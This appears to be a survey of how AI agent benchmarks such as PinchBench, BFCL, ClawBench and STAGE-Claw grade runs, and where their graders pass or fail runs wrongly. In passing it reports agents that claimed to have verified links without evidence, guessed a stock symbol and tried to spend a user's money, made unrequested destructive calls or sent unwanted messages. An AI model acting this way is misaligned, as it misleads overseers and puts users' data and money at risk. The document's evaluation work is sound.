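Kilo's *PinchBench 2.0 is here*, the announcement of the version released in May 2026, acknowledges problems with version 1. The most serious was that the leaderboard ranked runs by their mean score over the tasks they had completed, regardless of how many that was. An agent that did one easy task perfectly ranked above an agent that averaged 94.8% across all 23. The new leaderboard takes the number of completed tasks into account. If missing tasks count as zero, the one-task run's score falls from 100% to 4.3%.

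Kilo's example also shows that a PinchBench percentage isn't the share of tasks completed. A score of 94.8% on 23 tasks equals 21.8 tasks, so at least one task must have received partial credit.

The second fault was that at least one task was nearly impossible. Kilo reports "a 95% failure rate across 90% of models" and says it repaired or removed such tasks. The announcement doesn't name the task, but image generation is a plausible candidate. smolBSD's agent failed that task because it had no tool for making images. In a set of 23 tasks, one that every model fails lowers every score by up to 4.3 points but doesn't affect the ranking. It becomes a problem when only some runs have the tool it needs, because the score then depends partly on the installation.

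The third fault could make individual scores wrong without anyone noticing. PinchBench treated the transcript as complete as soon as the OpenClaw process ended, which wasn't always true, so grading could start on a partial transcript. The agent lost credit if the missing part contained a required tool call, and could get undeserved credit if it contained a forbidden action. Criteria that depended only on a finished file would not have been affected.

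Kilo also replaced its version labels. Version 1 had used strings of letters and digits from its code repository, so users couldn't tell from the labels what had changed between versions. This mattered because the graders were changing. PinchBench's change log for March and April 2026 includes the 3 a.m. fix and a correction to the number of emails expected in the email search task, from 12 to 11. The developers also removed some tasks' references to 2024, which confused agents that had the current date.

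The number of tasks grew from 23 to 148. Kilo chose the new ones by comparing the benchmark with more than 780 entries in its collection of OpenClaw usage examples. The Chinese-language notes give a lower count of about 120 tasks in the repository, and *OpenClaw-Skill*, a 2026 paper on training agents, used an expanded version with 123.

Many of the added tasks are questions about supplied data, such as which errors are most common in a server log or which countries are outliers in a table of life expectancy. According to the notes, spreadsheet and log analysis make up nearly half of the larger set. These tasks suit automated grading because the data doesn't change and the author can work out the answer in advance. But they move the benchmark further towards reading and reporting, and away from actions like sending and scheduling.

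Version 2.0 also changed the default judge from Anthropic's Claude Opus to the smaller, faster Claude Haiku. Kilo says this makes grading faster "without sacrificing accuracy", but gives no figures on how often the two judges agree. Opus and Haiku models also appear on the leaderboard, so a Claude model sometimes grades its own work.

### The leaderboard of May 2026

The Chinese-language notes include a May 2026 snapshot of the official leaderboard. The models are now several generations old, but its two columns of scores show how much the ranking depends on the measure.

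| Model | Success rate | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.6% | 73.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.3% | 64.8% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 89.5% | 87.7% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 89.5% | 88.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.0% | 75.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.9% | 71.0% |
| GLM-5V-Turbo | 86.6% | 65.1% |
| GLM-5-Turbo | 86.3% | 70.0% |
| Seed-2.0-Lite | 86.2% | 71.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 75.6% |

The first and tenth models differ by only 5.6 points in success rate, little more than one task is worth in the original set of 23. The same ten models span 23.9 points in average score, and their order is very different. Claude Haiku 4.5 drops from second place to last, and the two MiMo models, from the Chinese company Xiaomi, lead by 12 points or more.

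The first column is probably each model's best run and the second the average over its runs, since PinchBench's change log distinguishes "best" from "average" scores. A best score favors models with many submissions, because the best of twenty runs will usually beat the best of two, even for the same model. The average is less reliable if it includes runs that broke off for technical reasons. Neither column cleanly measures what a user should expect from a single attempt. The first-try success rates and variation between runs, added in version 2.0, come closer.

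Kilo Code's About page suggests that models scoring above 80% "are generally reliable for production coding workflows". All ten models are above 80% by success rate, but only the two MiMo models are by average score. The page gives no evidence for the threshold, and many of the tasks are unrelated to coding.

Scores from other sources vary even more. The notes cite a third-party ranking from April 2026 that gives Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, 34.8%. *OpenClaw-Skill* (2026) has four other results for the same model:

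| Task set | Best score | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 23 tasks | 67.5 | 53.8 |
| 123 tasks | 61.1 | 47.1 |

This model scored about 6.5 points lower on the expanded set by either measure, and its best scores were about 14 points higher than its averages. Testers can also change the conditions. *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026), a report on another small model, used Qwen3.7-Plus as the judge and allowed 10,800 seconds per task, 90 times the limit in the template. A longer limit is defensible for a slow model, but it makes the result difficult to compare with the official leaderboard. A PinchBench score is hard to interpret without knowing the version, the judge, the time limit and whether it is a best or an average.

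### State checks, judgments of text and transcript checks

*AcademiClaw* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of academic tasks for OpenClaw, summarizes PinchBench's grading method as "Output + LLM judge". That fairly describes most tasks, but it leaves out the transcript and uses "output" for two kinds of evidence.

A script can inspect some of the output, including the calendar file. One task asks for a project folder with source files, a README and a list of files to ignore, and another asks the agent to install an OpenClaw add-on. This kind of check can be shallow for programs. The weather task asks for a Python script that fetches a forecast and handles errors. A grader that looks only for the file and certain patterns in it would miss a crash that running the script would reveal.

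In other tasks the file only holds an answer. When asked for the deadline in the project notes, smolBSD's agent wrote "June 1, 2024" into `answer.txt`. The grader opens a file in the workspace, as in a state check, but it tests whether the agent gave the right answer. The same is true of the questions about PDFs and of many of the new log and spreadsheet tasks. Counting all of these tasks as state checks would make PinchBench look more like a test of actions than it is.

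Nine of the original 23 tasks ask mainly for prose: the blog post, the declining email, the rewrite of a robotic text, the market analysis and five summaries or reports. A script can confirm that the file exists and is about the right length, but the judge has to assess its quality. The judge's score needn't be weak evidence, because when a user wants a blog post, the text is the outcome and the judge reads it directly. But the judge's taste or accuracy may be poor, and it can't confirm some facts from the text alone.

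Only a small part of the benchmark depends on the transcript alone. The opening task asks for a greeting and produces no file, so only the agent's reply can be graded. The other cases are criteria about tool use within larger tasks. Version 1.1.0 fixed one of these criteria, in a task where the agent reads a configuration file and writes a program from it. The tool for reading files is called `read` in some harnesses and `read_file` in others, and the grader had not supported both names, so an agent could read the right file, write a correct program and still lose credit.

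## Grading the chosen action

The PinchBench criterion that depended on the name of the file-reading tool was a small case of action matching. In some benchmarks, such comparisons determine the whole score.

### Matching a function call

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) tests whether a language model can turn a request into correct tool calls. In *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) describe a grader that parses each call into an abstract syntax tree, a structure that separates the function's name from its arguments. The grader compares these parts with a reference call, so spacing and layout don't matter. No tool has to run, and Patil and colleagues say this makes the method quick and lets it work for thousands of functions.

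Inspect Evals' *BFCL*, a partial version of the benchmark for other testing software, includes a task about a loaded die. The die lands on six 60% of the time, and the user wants to know the chance of exactly five sixes in 20 rolls. The reference call is

`calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=5, p=0.6)`

A model could just as well count the rolls that are not sixes. Five sixes in 20 rolls means 15 other results, each with a probability of 40%, so the call could also be

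`calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=15, p=0.4)`

Both calls return about 0.0013. A grader that compares arguments rejects the second call, while a grader that runs the function and compares the numbers can accept it. This task comes from a part of BFCL that compares results, but other parts compare only structure. *Switchcraft* (2026), a paper on choosing a model for a tool call, lists correct calls that BFCL's checker rejected in those parts and proposes repairs.

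False passes can occur when a service refuses a request. Suppose a user asks for 100 Apple shares at $150 each, and the agent submits exactly the order in the reference. The order costs $15,000, but the account holds only $14,000, so the trading service rejects it. The run still passes because every call matches the reference, but the user gets no shares. In MedAgentBench, write requests never change a record, so every correct order also passes without taking effect.

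### BFCL's later state check

For conversations with several turns, BFCL's developers switched to checking simulated services, such as a file system, a trading account and a travel agency. The grader runs the model's calls on one copy of the services and the reference calls on another. *CAREFUL-Bench* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) reports, from a reading of the checker's code, that for a turn to pass, both copies must end in the same public state and the results the model received must include every result the reference calls returned.

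Because of the condition on results, the grade still depends partly on the path the reference took. Suppose the task is to move a report into an archive folder, and the reference uses the command `mv`. A model that copies the report, checks the copy and deletes the original leaves the same files in the same places. But if `mv` returns a message that the file has moved, the turn fails because this model never receives that message. *Asking Earns Nothing* (Liu and Han, 2026) confirms that the grader can reject a different sequence of calls that reaches the same goal. It also describes a model that failed for reporting "32.0 PSI" where the reference had "32 PSI".

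Extra calls, however, do not lower the score if the final state is right. A model can delete a file and recreate it, or read the same inbox four times, without losing a point. Kovalenko and Redchych replayed stored runs from 11 open models and looked for destructive calls that the task did not require. They count a call as destructive if it deletes or overwrites data, moves money, reaches other people or acts in the physical world. When unnecessary destructive calls counted as failures, the leading model lost 14.5 points. The ranking hardly changed (the rank correlation was 0.98), so the official score was a fair guide to which model was better, although it was a poor measure of how carefully each model worked.

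The state check did not eliminate wrong verdicts either. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026), three experts reviewed 200 BFCL runs by one model and disagreed with the official verdict on 40. In a set of 50 multi-turn tasks, 20 of the 25 official failures were state mismatches. Some of these were real omissions, but others came from punctuation or from fields unrelated to the task. Vaghasiya and colleagues have a competing benchmark to promote, but Liu and Han's PSI example is the same kind of error.

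### The same agents on recorded and live websites

Mind2Web grades agents on recorded pages, so the agents can't leave the annotator's route. Running them on the same tasks on live websites shows how much this restriction affects their results.

*GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded* (2024) reports a test of agents on 90 tasks, using both live sites and recordings. The researchers reworded only the tasks that had gone out of date. On the live sites, a person monitored each agent for actions that might have real consequences and judged whether it had completed the task. On the recordings, a strict rule required every step to match, and a looser rule allowed one wrong step. Agents completed substantially more tasks on the live sites than under the strict rule. The researchers attribute this difference to the fact that many tasks have several workable plans, but the recording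 contains only one.

Moving from recordings to live sites also reversed the order of two models. FLAN-T5-XL, a small model fine-tuned for web tasks, had a much higher step success rate than GPT-4 on the recordings. On the live sites, GPT-4 completed 4.4 percentage points more tasks. That is a difference of four tasks out of 90, so GPT-4's lead could be chance, but FLAN-T5-XL's large advantage had clearly disappeared. Perhaps fine-tuning had taught it to click where annotators click, which helps more on recordings than on live sites.

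*WebCanvas* (2024) made a similar comparison with MindAct, the agent introduced alongside Mind2Web, but the two sets of scores measure different things. The recorded test requires every action to match, while the live test checks whether the agent reaches certain intermediate states. In the live test, the best model reached 48.8% of these states but finished only 23.1% of the tasks. Scores from recordings can therefore be too generous when they count successful steps and too harsh when they require a strict match over the whole task.

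Live tests are harder to grade and to repeat. *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025) notes that checks on intermediate states can stop working when a website changes, and *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) says such changes make automatic grading difficult on live sites. Even so, *WebRetriever* (2026) describes a shift towards live testing, because recordings show little about how an agent explores a site or copes with changes.

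WebPageBench's event logs solve part of the problem. Depending on the version of the page, an agent may pick a date from a pop-up calendar or type it into a field, but Emelyanov and colleagues designed both controls to log the same event. The grader generally accepts the required events in any order, so an agent can take a different route without failing.

### Blocking the last request

An agent on a live website can buy things, send messages and apply for jobs in someone's name. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which has 153 tasks on 144 live sites, prevents this by blocking one request per task. For each task, a person completes the workflow and marks the final HTTP request, the message from the browser that would place the order or submit the application. When an agent triggers a matching request, the software saves its contents and stops it before it reaches the site. Everything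 up to that point is live, including logins, form validation and bot defences.

The saved request is better evidence than a matching click because it can contain the items, address and quantities that the agent was about to submit. But an incomplete request can still pass a simple check. In a task on Soko Glam, a cosmetics shop, the checkout page sent a matching request while the agent was still typing the address. The request passed the automatic format check even though its address, city and phone fields were empty. Zhang and colleagues avoided this false pass by having a model judge compare the agent's whole run with the human's.

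On DoorDash, a food delivery site, Claude Sonnet 4.6 concluded that its order was correct, but the final request lacked a required cart identifier, so the order would have failed even without the block. ClawBench's failure analysis also lists the agent's choice of a 20-piece box of McNuggets instead of two 10-piece boxes as an error, although the instruction asked for "one 20 pc McNuggets". ClawBench is meant to accept any route to an equivalent result, but here the comparison with a human run seems to have caused the main problem with action matching, which is that a valid choice is marked wrong because it differs from the reference.

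ClawBench's scores also depend less on captured requests than one would expect from its design. The eight models' published success rates work out to 215 passes in 1,224 runs, but the software captured a final request in only 111 runs. At least 104 of the passes, nearly half, therefore came from runs with no captured request. The rules allow such a pass if the agent completes every earlier step and is then blocked at an accepted end point, and the judge decides whether that happened.

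A human reviewer checked the judge's verdicts on two of the models. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the judge passed 51 runs and the human passed 53, including 47 that both passed. For GPT-5.4, the judge passed 10 runs and the human passed 13, but they disagreed on 23 of the 153 runs, so they passed none of the same runs. The published agreement rate of 85% for GPT-5.4 comes entirely from runs that both marked as failures.

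Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best score on ClawBench, 33.3%, far below the results that Zhang and colleagues cite for the same model on simulated websites and desktops. This doesn't contradict the earlier finding that agents did better on live sites than on recordings, because ClawBench has different tasks and its agents often ran into bot detection or stopped before the final click.

Because the site never receives the request, the grader can't check whether it would have succeeded. The bank might have declined the card, or another customer might have taken the last table. ClawBench also excludes tasks that it can't make safe by blocking one request, such as those with several irreversible steps.

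### The case for grading decisions

Grading a decision is cheap and safe. A single-turn BFCL task needs one model response and no working service, whereas one pass through ClawBench with Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost about $1,150 in model fees. Comparing the same response with a fixed reference also produces the same verdict every time, and a wrong call can't harm anyone.

Grading the chosen action can also show where a run went wrong. If an appointment is missing from a calendar, the final state does not show whether the agent chose the wrong tool, got the date wrong or never tried. *PluginEval* (2026) separates missing tools, wrong arguments and needless calls, and divides wrong arguments into errors of time, missing values and incorrect values. *Prefix Executability* (2026) replays increasingly long sequences of a model's BFCL calls, each starting from the first call, instead of scoring only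 the complete sequence. This can help find the call where the error began.

BFCL tests whether a model can refrain from acting by including requests for which it should make no call. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) warns that a model that fails to respond can do well on these by accident. A fair test therefore also has to include requests on which the model should act.

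Liu and Han built such a test from BFCL's tasks. Two of BFCL's four multi-turn categories remove a necessary value or function from one turn, and the model is supposed to ask for it or point out that it is missing. The official grader skips that turn. In one task, the user wants to buy 100 shares at $150 but doesn't name the company. Qwen3.6-27B guessed Apple, which happened to be right. GPT-5.4, given an added instruction not to ask questions, guessed the symbol "PROM" and tried to spend $15,000 of the user's money on it. The simulated service rejected the order and the state stayed the same, so GPT-5.4 went on to pass the task.

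Liu and Han paired 223 incomplete requests with the complete versions of the same requests. They counted any attempt to change the environment, even if the service rejected it, and calculated

decision accuracy = ½ × (share of complete requests on which the model acted + share of incomplete requests on which it held back).

A model scores 50% if it always acts or if it never acts. A guess counts as an error even if it turns out well.

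| Model | Acted on complete requests | Held back on incomplete requests | Decision accuracy | Official score on the incomplete tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 83.4% | 78.0% | 80.7% | 32.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 91.5% | 63.2% | 77.4% | 52.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 97.8% | 56.5% | 77.1% | 58.7% |
| gemma-4-E4B-it | 83.4% | 52.0% | 67.7% | 22.9% |

GPT-5.4 made the best decisions of the seven models tested but came sixth on the official score. Telling it not to ask questions raised its official score by 13.5 to 23.5 points, depending on the category, but hardly changed its decision accuracy. Part of the official gain reflected a real improvement, because in about 55% of the runs that changed from fail to pass, GPT-5.4 had stopped making calls partway through the conversation without the instruction and kept making them with it.

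This measure's weakness is that someone has to define the right decision. When a function was missing, models sometimes reached the correct state with other functions, which counts as a failure to ask under Liu and Han's strict scoring. Giving credit for these solutions raised every model's score by one to three points and left GPT-5.4 in first place.

In safety tests, the attempt matters even if it fails. If an agent tries to delete a customer database but lacks permission, a check of the final state finds nothing wrong, even though the agent would have deleted the database if it had permission. The final state also doesn't show whether the agent asked first. Kovalenko and Redchych added a simulated user who could approve or refuse destructive calls. Of the 712 conversations that required destructive calls, no model completed more than six with approval for every such call.

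An attempt is enough to show that an agent did something it should have avoided, but not that it completed a task, because a correct request can still fail. Grading decisions one at a time also reveals little about whether an agent can recover from errors. Most of the data used in *Switchcraft* has the same limitation as Mind2Web, because each turn starts from the reference history.

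## Checking the state an agent leaves behind

Many benchmarks grade the state of the test environment after the run instead of the agent's calls, because a correct call can still fail.

Liang and colleagues define each task in STAGE-Claw by five parts:

B = (q, E₀, G, R, V).

The agent gets the prompt q and the starting environment E₀, which consists of a set of tools and their initial state s₀. The target G, the scoring guide R and the verifier V, a program that inspects the result, stay hidden. The state of the environment is the combined state of all its tools, so the calendar, the mailbox and the files count together. A run succeeds when

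sₙ ∈ S_G,

where S_G is the set of final states that meet the target. A state belongs to this set only if it contains the required changes and preserves the relevant parts of what was there before.

A verifier can only approximate S_G, the set of final states that satisfy the goal. Accepting a state outside S_G is a false pass, and rejecting a state inside it is a false fail. State checks differ mostly in whether they accept too few states or too many.

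### From reset to score

The check depends on a known starting point. If an earlier run left a 3 p.m. meeting with Bob in the calendar and nobody cleared it, the next agent can pass by doing nothing. In STAGE-Claw, a checking agent therefore tests the reset by building each environment twice from a clean state and comparing snapshots of the files, calendar, reminders, notes and email.

A reset restores only what the benchmark's developers control. One task in WildClawBench is to copy the biographies of people named in the Chinese Wikipedia article on Emperor Huan of Han. The grader compares the copies with stored text. Each run gets a fresh container, but Wikipedia's editors can change the articles, so an accurate copy of a changed article could fail.

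A known starting state can be messy. *ClawForge* (2026) objects that most interactive benchmarks start their tasks from a clean state. A real calendar might already contain a half-finished entry for the meeting, and an agent that added a second one would make things worse. Liang and colleagues build in some problems of this kind, including conflicting sources, outdated items and leftover test records.

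The agent must not be able to find the answer while it works, so Ding and colleagues copy WildClawBench's reference answers and grading files into the container only after the agent's process has ended. If an agent runs out of time, they stop it and grade whatever it has produced, so a run can earn points even if the agent never reported finishing.

The time limit can affect the score. Lv, Li and colleagues (2026) rescored their *REALCLAWBENCH* runs under different limits. With the standard 600 seconds, 55.8% of runs passed. A limit of 300 seconds would have reduced this to 53.3%, and 900 seconds would have raised it only to 56.2%, so the limit explains few of the failures in that benchmark.

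After the run, the grader reads the state through a channel the agent does not control. STAGE-Claw runs on macOS and uses a different method for each application. It hashes file paths and contents, and it lists the next 30 days of calendar events with a command-line program. Short scripts collect the names of reminders and the titles of notes, and others count the emails under certain labels.

A verifier has to read every detail of the state that the task depends on. A list of reminder names doesn't show whether a reminder is set for Monday or Tuesday, and the calendar query would miss an event five weeks away.

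The agent wrote much of the state, so not all of it is trustworthy, even when it is read independently. Liang and colleagues describe a run in which DeepSeek V4 Pro claimed to have verified web addresses, but the record of its tool calls contained no evidence that it had. If an agent writes "all links verified" in a report, reading the file can confirm only that the agent wrote those words.

The last step is to turn the comparison into a score. STAGE-Claw defines a run as successful only if the resulting state is in S_G, but its published results are average scores out of 100 and the share of tasks on which a model scored above 60. These figures are more lenient than the definition because a run can score above 60 with a required change still missing.

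### One small calendar under different checks

A calendar with two entries is enough to show how the checks differ.

| ID | Title | Start | Guest | Note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Budget review | 14:00 | Bob | (empty) |
| 2 | Call | 16:00 | Ana | (empty) |

The user says, "Move my meeting with Bob to 3 p.m. and add a note asking him to bring the figures." In the reference solution, entry 1 starts at 15:00, its note reads "Bring the figures", and nothing else changes.

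The simplest check requires the final calendar to equal this reference. A second method uses assertions, which are statements that must be true of the final state. Here the author might assert that Bob has a meeting at 15:00, that he has none at 14:00, and that the note contains the word "figures". A before-and-after comparison keeps these assertions and also limits what may change, in this example to the start time and note of entry 1.

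| What the agent did | Acceptable? | Equality | Assertions | Before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moved the meeting and wrote "Bring the figures" | Yes | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Moved the meeting and wrote "Please bring the figures" | Yes | **False fail** | Pass | Pass |
| Deleted the meeting and created a new one with the right details | Yes | **False fail** | Pass | **False fail** |
| Made the right changes but also deleted Ana's call | No | Fail | **False pass** | Fail |
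| Moved the meeting and wrote "No need to bring the figures" | No | Fail | **False pass** | **False pass** |

No check classifies all five runs correctly. Equality makes P a single state, so it rejects both bad runs but also two of the three good ones. The assertions accept all five runs, including the two bad ones. The before-and-after comparison applies the same assertions and adds a condition, so it can remove false passes but may also reject good runs that the assertions accept.

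In τ-bench and τ²-bench, the agent acts as a customer-service worker who has to follow a written policy. According to *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026), both benchmarks check whether the final database equals the goal state. AgentBench's table hash also tests for equality.

An equality check works well when a task has only one right result. For example, an airline's policy can determine whether a customer gets a refund, and the customer can specify the flight and the card. The agent then has no free text to write and no equally good options to choose between, so S_G may contain just one state. If the agent can word a note itself, the task needs a different check, or an equality check that ignores the wording.

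τ²-bench adds a complication, because the simulated customer can also act on the shared environment. The final state then depends on both parties. An agent may give the right instructions and still fail because the simulated customer didn't follow them.

**Assertions.** WebArena has 812 tasks on copies of a shop, a forum, a code-hosting site and a map. Its grader checks either the agent's answer or the final state of the site. For a task such as posting a comment, checking the relevant page for the required content is easier than comparing the entire site with a reference, because a busy site records visits, times and automatically assigned numbers unrelated to the task.

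Checking the final state can miss damage that no assertion covers, such as Ana's deleted call in the table. A test author can add an assertion to catch such damage, but has to think of that particular mistake in advance.

**Before-and-after comparison.** AppWorld simulates nine everyday apps, which agents operate by writing code. Koc, Washikar and colleagues note that the tests for its 750 tasks also fail a run that makes changes nobody requested. The tests compare the apps' state before and after the run, so a test's author only has to specify what may change. The comparison catches any other change, such as the deletion of Ana's call, without the author having to predict it.

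Writing that list of permitted changes is the difficult part. Using an app can cause harmless changes, such as a new entry in the search history, and a strict comparison would fail the run unless the author had excluded them. The replacement run in the table fails for a similar reason. The calendar looks the same to the user, but the author allowed entry 1 to be edited, not deleted. The comparison can also be too lenient. In the run with the misleading note, the agent was supposed to change the note field, so the comparison permits the change, and only a keyword check tests the note's meaning.

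**Scripts on a computer or phone.** The two entries could instead be in a desktop calendar program that the agent operates by clicking and typing. OSWorld has 369 tasks of this kind in real desktop environments, each graded by its own script. According to *ClawProBench* (2026), OSWorld's setting includes the graphical interface, applications, files and operating system state. AndroidWorld applies the same approach to a phone.

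A script has to find the data before it can apply any of the checks in the table. If the agent changes the time to 15:00 but doesn't press "Save", the screen shows 15:00 while the stored calendar still has 14:00. A script that reads the stored data will correctly fail the run, but a grader that looks at a screenshot might pass it. However, if the program keeps a saved change in memory before writing it to disk, a script that reads the file too early will fail a run that succeeded.

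The evidence is also easy to lose, because the next reset wipes the machine. This may be why Gao and Zhou could not use the saved files to confirm or refute half of the AndroidWorld runs they examined.

In SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench, the grader runs code as well as looking at stored data. Suppose the agent has to repair `move_event`, a function that should move a calendar entry to a given time. To check how the code the agent leaves behind behaves, a test loads the two-entry calendar, calls `move_event(1, "15:00")` and checks that entry 1 has moved and entry 2 hasn't.

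One test covers only one input. A function that ignores its second argument and always moves the entry to 15:00 would pass, so the author needs a second test with another time. A good repair can also fail if the function returns "3 p.m." where the test expects "15:00", even if the user didn't specify a format.

SWE-bench uses two kinds of tests. Some fail before the repair and must pass afterwards, which shows that the bug is gone. Others pass before the repair and must still pass afterwards. These can catch damage to the rest of the program, but only to behaviour that a test covers.

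Lv and colleagues describe a repair task in RealClawBench that combines tests with simpler text checks. A login program could reveal access tokens in an error message, and the agent had to change the program so that it passed the message through an existing cleaning function first. The verifier checked that the unsafe expression was gone, that the program still raised an error, and that several important functions still existed. It also required the tests to run and the agent to print a confirmation.

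Of the runs Lv and colleagues examined, 18 passed and 26 failed. Some agents damaged the file by deleting whole functions, which the check for existing functions caught. Others made the correct repair but didn't print the confirmation. Those failures are fair if the test is whether agents follow instructions completely, but they are little evidence of whether agents can fix the leak. A text search for the unsafe expression can also miss a leak. If the agent stored the message in a variable and put that variable into the error, the expression would be gone but the leak would remain. Only a test that triggered the error and read the message would catch it.

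### Where the OpenClaw benchmarks get their tasks

Four benchmarks from 2026 apply these methods to the kind of work people give OpenClaw. Their tasks come from different sources, so their scores cover different parts of that work.

Ding and colleagues wrote the 60 tasks of WildClawBench by hand, with eight researchers spending two weeks on them. The tasks include negotiating a meeting time over several emails, clipping the goals from a football match and resisting a malicious instruction hidden in a document. The team tested candidate tasks on several models and kept a task only if two models' scores differed by at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. This removed tasks that every model or no model solved. This selection makes the benchmark better at distinguishing models, but it also means that a score of 60% is not an estimate of how often an agent succeeds at ordinary work.

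Each of STAGE-Claw's 40 tasks started as a short description of a situation in which someone might use an assistant. An agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 turned each description into a full task with an environment, a prompt, the correct result and a verifier. A second agent checked the tasks, which needed an average of 2.67 rounds of repair. Three human annotators then reviewed 46 candidates and rejected 6. Each accepted task cost about $35 to $40 and took one to two hours to build.

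RealClawBench comes closest to actual use. Lv and colleagues started with 110,170 sessions in which employees of one organization used OpenClaw at work, 76,155 of which involved tools. They removed duplicates and automatic messages, discarded unclear requests, and kept only sessions with a result a program could check. After sampling and manual review, 281 tasks remained. The researchers rewrote each request to make sense on its own and rebuilt the files the agent would need.

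The mix of task types in the final set stayed close to that of the original sessions, but requests that depended on private services, passwords or a graphical interface were more likely to drop out because they were hard to rebuild. Lv and colleagues kept some of these requests by replacing the services with prepared data, and rejected the rest. Of the final tasks, 31% are questions about data or code, 22% are code repairs and 20% ask for new files. Most of the others involve building software projects or running commands. A benchmark of real requests can therefore contain few real emails or bookings, which are among the hardest actions to reproduce.

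ShellBench also starts from real use, but its tasks are based on written scenarios rather than copied from real sessions. Koc, Washikar and colleagues sorted about 10.5 million requests to personal assistants into clusters, and GPT-6.1 Sol wrote a typical scenario for each of 233 clusters. Independent developers then built tasks from these scenarios, with invented emails, receipts, spreadsheets and chat logs. Two people checked each environment, and two others reviewed the finished task. The benchmark has 100 everyday tasks, and the median number of files across 90 of them is 188.

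### What their graders inspect

All four benchmarks can detect when an agent claims to have written a file but hasn't. They differ much more in how they treat a calendar entry or an email.

STAGE-Claw requires agents to make changes in the real applications. In one task, Qwen3.5-Plus had to write a report on a company's competitors, schedule follow-up events and save a note. It analysed the competitors well and noticed that one was only a rumour. But it wrote the events to an .ics file and the note to a Markdown file instead of creating them in Apple Calendar and Apple Notes, and the run failed. In PinchBench's calendar task, an .ics file is enough to pass.

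Liang and colleagues also tested how much this requirement affects scores. They ran two models on the original tasks and on versions where agents only had to describe the changes in text. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 66.7 on the text version and 59.8 on the original, and Qwen3.5-Plus scored 64.6 and 59.7. The text version therefore overstated what the agents could do by only about five to seven points.

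Most of that difference came from a few runs. Of the 80 pairs of runs, 7 had what Liang and colleagues call an execution failure, with an average gap of 77 points. In another 13, the described state differed from the real one, and the average gap was 14 points. The 7 execution failures therefore contributed almost three times as much as the 13 mismatches (7 × 77 = 539, against 13 × 14 = 182). The main evaluation ran each task only once, so some of those failures may have been bad luck.

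In WildClawBench, scripts check files for the right format, numbers or text, and sometimes check that the agent left no extra files. For email, calendar and chat, the grader reads the services' logs to see which actions the agent took and whether the recipients and attachments were right. In one task, the agent has to read the user's messages and list what the user needs to do. The log shows whether the agent also sent a message, which counts as a safety failure and can't be detected from the list alone.

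One WildClawBench task tests for unwanted side effects by checking that the agent does not silently overwrite a file. In the published single runs, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and MiniMax M2.7 all scored zero on it.

WildClawBench uses GPT-5.4 as a model judge for reports, images and videos. Some of its other checks cover only the agent's output. In one debugging task, the agent has to repair an image-recognition program, but the score is the number of test cases with accurate enough predictions in a results file. If the agent could produce those predictions some other way, it would get the points without fixing the bugs.

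RealClawBench scores agents with programs rather than a model judge. These verifiers inspect the final workspace and the text the agent printed, and can run short commands. They check, for example, whether a file exists, has the right structure or contains the right data. Lv and colleagues removed tasks that would have needed subjective judgment. They acknowledge that the verifiers can still miss poor design, insecure code and code that is hard to maintain, and may give no credit for useful partial progress.

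In a separate experiment, Lv and colleagues measured how much evidence from a run helps a model judge assess it. People labelled one run for each of the 281 tasks as done, partly done, failed, unclear or missing. A model judge that saw only the task, the scoring guide and the agent's final output matched the human label in 31.7% of cases. When the judge also saw the verifier's results, summaries of the tool calls and other evidence from the run, agreement rose to 81.5%.

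With the extra evidence, the rate at which the judge wrongly marked a run as done fell from 21.0% to 4.2%, and the rate at which it failed to recognise finished work fell from 64.9% to 12.3%. This is a strong argument against judging agents by their final output alone, but it is weaker evidence for the model judge, because the extra evidence included the verdict of a program that had already checked the work.

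ShellBench mostly grades written work. In 86 of its 100 tasks, a model judge reads the final workspace. Four more tasks have an answer saved inside an application, and the other ten have code tests. In the dinner task, which is typical, the agent has to find a restaurant that a group of friends can reach, afford and eat at. Marlowe Bistro is listed as open, but an email confirms a private event there that evening. The user asked for advice, so the agent writes a recommendation and the judge can assess the actual result, but the task doesn't test whether the agent could book a table.

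Requiring attempts to meet every criterion greatly lowered the pass rate on this task. Of 846 attempts, 828 chose the right restaurant, but only 220 passed. Another 518 failed only because the note didn't name the files behind its claims about budget and timing. Without that criterion, the pass rate would have been 87% instead of 26%. The criterion is fair because the user had asked for the sources, but the low pass rate doesn't mean the agents had trouble choosing the right restaurant.

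All-or-nothing grading also makes the judge's errors matter more, because one wrongly failed criterion fails the whole run. Human annotators checked a sample of the judge's decisions and disagreed with 12 of 198 passes and 16 of 80 fails. If one in five failed criteria is a mistake, some runs that failed by a single criterion should have passed. Koc, Washikar and colleagues did not compare human and model verdicts on whole runs, so it is unknown how much these errors affect the scores.

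### Current results

The best scores on the four benchmarks look similar, but they measure different things.

| Benchmark | Tasks | What the score is | Best model | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildClawBench | 60 | Average score, with partial credit | GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.2% |
| RealClawBench | 281 | Share of tasks passed, averaged over three runs | Claude Opus 4.7 | 65.8% |
| STAGE-Claw | 40 | Average points out of 100 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 77.1 |
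| ShellBench | 100 | Share of attempts that met every criterion | GPT-6 Astra | 62.5% |

Only ShellBench has results for the newest models, from runs between November 7 and December 2, 2026. The WildClawBench result comes from the leaderboard Ding and colleagues had published by August. The RealClawBench and STAGE-Claw results are for models from spring 2026 or earlier.

DeepSeek V4 Pro is the only model with a score on all four benchmarks. In OpenClaw, it scored 43.7% on WildClawBench, 59.8% on RealClawBench, 59.8 on STAGE-Claw and 22.3% on ShellBench. Its low ShellBench score probably reflects the strict grading as well as harder tasks.

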